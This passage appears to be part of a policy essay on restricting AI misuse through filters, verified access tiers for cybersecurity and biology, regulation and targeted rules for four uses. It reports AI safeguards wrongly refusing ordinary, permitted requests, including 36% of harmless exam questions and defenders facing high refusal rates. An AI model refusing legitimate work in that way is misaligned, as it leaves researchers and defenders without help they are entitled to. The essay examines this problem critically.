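Nuclear weapons meet the first two conditions. Defending against them is so difficult that governments try to stop other countries from getting them at all.

The last condition depends partly on how well a filter can tell good uses from bad ones. Anderljung and Hazell cite an early OpenAI tool for detecting AI-written text, which caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. A misuse filter that had the same error rates and blocked everything it flagged would stop 26% of misuse and 9% of good use, a ratio of 2.9. If misuse did a fifth as much harm as good use did good, the filter would prevent only 0.58 times as much harm as the benefit it blocked (0.2 × 2.9).

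A developer can do better by looking at many requests from each user. Suppose the developer investigates anyone whose requests trigger the same filter at least four times out of ten. If the filter's mistakes are independent, this would catch about 25% of users who make only harmful requests and 0.9% of honest users, a ratio of 28 instead of 2.9. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a marketer who sends many similar emails may trigger the filter repeatedly.

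### Differential access

Differential access is a proposal to give cyber defenders an advantage by varying who can use which capabilities. It has three levels:

| Approach | Kind of capability | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower risk, including anything open models already do as well | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders |
| Manage access | Medium risk | Defenders who pass checks and accept monitoring |
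| Deny by default | Highest risk, such as hacking skills comparable to a state's | A few selected defenders |

To choose a level, a developer first assesses what the model can do now and what others could make it do with more training or better tools. The developer then sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source software, and looks for defenders who can help reach it. It considers whether those defenders can use the model securely and how much other people depend on their work.

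Many skills serve both attack and defense, so the proposal does not try to sort them into good and bad. For example, many vetted security researchers might get access to a model that can write exploits, as long as the developer monitors how they use it. The owner of a more dangerous model could keep control of it and use it to test other organizations' defenses on their behalf, so those organizations would learn about their weaknesses without getting the model.

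This addresses the problem that the organizations most in need of help are often the least able to keep a powerful model secure. Strict selection would leave out many small businesses and poorly staffed hospitals, which could benefit only indirectly, through software suppliers or security companies that serve them. The proposal also covers only cybersecurity. A biology program would need to judge laboratories by different standards, such as biosafety and the purpose of their research.

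### Verified access for cybersecurity

Access to cyber capabilities should reach defenders broadly but "scale with trust," according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic now offer several tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, checking flaws |
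| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Authorized attempts to break into systems, developing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Reviewing code, responding to attacks, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organizations | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research |

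Programmers can review code and patch known flaws with Anthropic's public models without special approval. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is for people whose work the public safeguards block. Individuals show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work.

Red Team applicants also need evidence of their expertise. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide evidence such as a client reference. Applicants must attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

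Anthropic prohibits even approved users from using its models for extortion, election interference, physical damage or mass destruction of data. Approval normally covers only an organization's own systems, so a security firm needs further permission to work for clients. Anthropic usually keeps records of approved users' activity to help detect misuse.

OpenAI has similar limits, and approval for one tier does not unlock every model in it. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless an organization has Red approval. OpenAI's specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval on top of Red.

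Individuals must pass a government ID check and use a physical security key to sign in, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The key makes it harder for a criminal to get around the identity check by stealing an approved person's account.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed the longer reviews further. An intruder can spread through a network in less than an hour, so organizations need to apply before an attack begins.

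As their safeguards improve, developers can also change which uses are open to the public and which require verification. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a September change that lets the public use Claude Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, but not to write exploits for them. Requests for exploits still go to an Opus model. This division is sensible because people must find a flaw before they can repair it. Its drawback is that defenders also use exploits, to confirm that flaws are real.

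### Verified access for biology

Access is narrower in biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organizations. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and their research must fit their institution's mission. They also need a way for staff to report misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats. If they suspect misuse or unauthorized access, they must tell OpenAI within 24 hours.

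These checks cover a user's purpose because the content of a request often doesn't reveal it. As Anthropic explains, scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and a common blood-pressure drug came from research on snake venom. Someone planning harm can also describe their work as ordinary research.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it estimated that waiting for more precise safeguards would delay the whole model by weeks or months. By August it allowed most health and educational questions, but it still sent work on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. That month, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits per project, but biologists and chemists could not use the credits on the company's best models.

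By the end of August, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in what became its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Verified scientists get Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards that allow professional research. The program should make the public restrictions less of a hindrance, but only for the scientists it admits. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

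Outsiders also have trouble judging how strict the restrictions need to be. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic gave outside reviewers a near-final version of the model to assess some risks, but disclosed no such review of chemical and biological risks.

### Who gets wrongly refused

An early test of Fable 5 on the site seconds0 found that its safeguards blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions (36%). The test included so much biology and medicine that the overall rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. But it does show that the safeguards are imprecise, since they blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and only 11 of 15 on virology. They blocked none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

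Anthropic's August update reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in its own testing. The same reduction would lower the block rate in the exam test to about 5%, though the two figures come from different sets of requests. In cybersecurity, programmers can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Part of that drop comes from allowing people to search for flaws, not from better recognition of harmless requests.

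Defenders have complained too. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many were getting high refusal rates from leading models. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes Claude refusing to help him look for patterns in the settings of a common programming tool. Such anecdotes show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

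Approved users still get refusals, and the checks used to verify them can fail. OpenAI removed some individual users from Daybreak Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and told them to apply again. In its notice, OpenAI did not give the number of accounts or report any misuse.

Neither company's description of its program gives a rate of misuse by approved users. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell whether the checks are too loose or needlessly strict. Without helping anyone get past the checks, the companies could publish how many people apply, how many they reject, how many rejections they later reverse and how many approved users they remove for misuse.

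### Arguments for broad and restricted access

Small defenders have the most to lose from strict access rules. A volunteer may be an excellent programmer but have no company, accreditation or security staff to satisfy a reviewer. Access tiers for individuals partly address this problem, and one well-equipped supplier can protect thousands of customers. But neither helps a defender who needs an advanced tool to test their own unusual system.

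Restrictions also give a few companies power over everyone else's security. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion. If OpenAI denies an individual's verification, its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. Both companies also sell security products, and Anthropic does not yet approve outside products that would let customers instruct its less restricted models directly. Published criteria and an independent appeal would reduce this power without making the capability available to everyone, but neither would help a researcher whose government bars them from access.

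Supporters of broad access also argue that attackers will find substitutes. This argument is persuasive when an equally good open-weight model is free to download, but weaker when the substitute is less capable, costly to run or months away. Anderljung and Hazell argue that a restriction can be worthwhile even if determined people get around it, because fewer people will be able to cause harm.

The main reason to restrict access is that some mistakes can't be undone. A developer can widen access later, but can't recall published weights. Suppose a model would bring $100 million of benefit a month, and three more months of testing would prevent a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. Waiting costs $300 million and saves $1 billion on average. If the chance is only 0.1%, waiting saves an average of $100 million, which is less than it costs. The argument depends heavily on a probability that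 is very hard to estimate for biology.

The case for delaying access is stronger when defenses take a long time to reach people, since a vaccine or a patch does little good before people have it. But a delay helps only if somebody uses the time to improve defenses. A restriction with no plan for repairs or vaccine research can leave defenders just as exposed when it ends, and in the meantime it may keep useful tools from the people doing that work. An end date, or a condition for ending the restriction, makes this drawback harder to forget.

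### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties also apply to models with open weights. The Act does not list who may use a model or prescribe the access tiers that OpenAI and Anthropic use, though a developer could meet its duties with verified access.

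The Act also has transparency rules, which require that people be able to tell they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. In July 2026, Anthropic and 190 others signed a code of practice on AI-generated content. Anthropic says the code required it to add an invisible watermark to text from models it released after August 2. Regulators, fact-checkers and some other organizations can apply to use a tool that detects the watermark.

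The US government has intervened more directly in who can use particular models. The temporary export controls behind the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied only to foreigners. Mythos 5.1 also went first to US organizations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to include partners abroad. Nationality is a poor way to separate attackers from defenders, since each country has both.

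Checking every user's identity would avoid another complete shutdown, but it would reduce privacy. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* notes that the company could end up storing ID scans and photos or videos of users. Collecting this data seems easier to justify for a small group with access to dangerous capabilities than for everyone who uses AI for ordinary tasks such as writing an email.

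### Rules for four uses

Anderljung and Hazell's conditions give different results for the four uses:

| Use | Do later measures work? | Possible harm | Can a restriction be targeted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Yes, where repairs are fast | Usually limited, but severe for critical systems | Partly, by restricting exploits more than searches |
| Advanced biology | Often too slowly | Catastrophic and irreversible | Fairly well, because few people need the riskiest skills |
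| Scam-like writing | Often, if a bank can stop the payment | Serious for victims, but spread over many cases | Poorly, because honest messages look the same |
| Political persuasion | Partly, if corrections reach people | Hard to measure | Partly, by restricting false claims |

#### Finding software flaws

Anyone should be able to use AI to find and repair software flaws, but only verified users should be able to use it to develop exploits. If a new model is suddenly much better at hacking than earlier ones, its developer can release it only to defenders for a short period. Beyond that, funding repairs will probably help more than further restrictions, because many volunteer maintainers already have more reports of flaws than they can handle.

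Defenders need people's time as well as free use of a model. Hoodline's *Claude Cash Blitz* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered state, local, tribal and territorial governments up to $15 million in credits, and hands-on help, to find and fix flaws. For comparison, if a seven-person team like the one in Microsoft and GitHub's pilot cost $7,000 a day and spent two days on each project, checking reports for the 680 open-source projects that Anthropic has contacted would cost about $9.5 million. Maintainers would still need paid time to review and release the fixes.

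#### Advanced biology

The case for restricting the model is strongest in biology, because the harm could be irreversible and vaccines take a long time to develop. Access should stay open for schoolwork and medical questions, but advanced work on pathogens and toxins should go through verified institutions. Nobody has measured how much the newest models help in the laboratory, so the restriction is a precaution. Developers should relax it if better trials show little added risk.

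DNA order screening is still necessary, because a restriction on one company's model doesn't apply to other companies' models. A supplier that checks its orders can stop a dangerous one whether the buyer used a restricted model, an open one or none. Anderljung and Hazell likewise think that screening orders for chemical synthesis probably matters more for toxins than restricting the AI. Screening every supplier's orders would also hinder honest researchers less than blocking their questions, since most of them could design experiments freely and face a check only when they bought materials.

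#### Scam-like writing

Verified access makes little sense for ordinary persuasive writing. Anderljung and Hazell note that a phishing email can look just like a marketing email, so a strict filter would block many honest businesses. Developers can still investigate accounts that repeatedly produce suspicious messages.

Banks and platforms are in a better position to act. A bank could briefly delay a large first payment to a new account while it checks with the customer, without affecting most everyday payments. Liability rules can give companies a reason to pay for such checks. In the United States, credit card holders can dispute unauthorized charges above $50, so card companies have a strong incentive to prevent fraud. Earlier defenses against spam also worked without restricting who could write emails. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam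 if companies did not invest in filters.

#### Political persuasion

Identity checks would be even worse for political argument, because they would let developers decide who may campaign with the best tools. Developers should instead stop their models from inventing evidence, whichever side they argue for. This restriction weakened arguments for conspiracy theories far more than arguments against them. It would not stop campaigns that mislead people with carefully chosen facts, or anyone using an open-weight model.

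Social media platforms can make it harder to run large numbers of fake accounts, for example by checking identities or charging a small fee. These measures would also burden people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, so platforms should limit them to accounts that post on a very large scale.

Campaigns should also have to disclose when a chatbot is trying to persuade people and who is paying for it. A watermark can't do this, because it shows only that an AI probably helped write the text. Disclosure lets people and independent auditors see whose interests the chatbot serves, and honest campaigns lose almost nothing by it. It will not protect people from false claims, though, because it barely makes an argument less persuasive.
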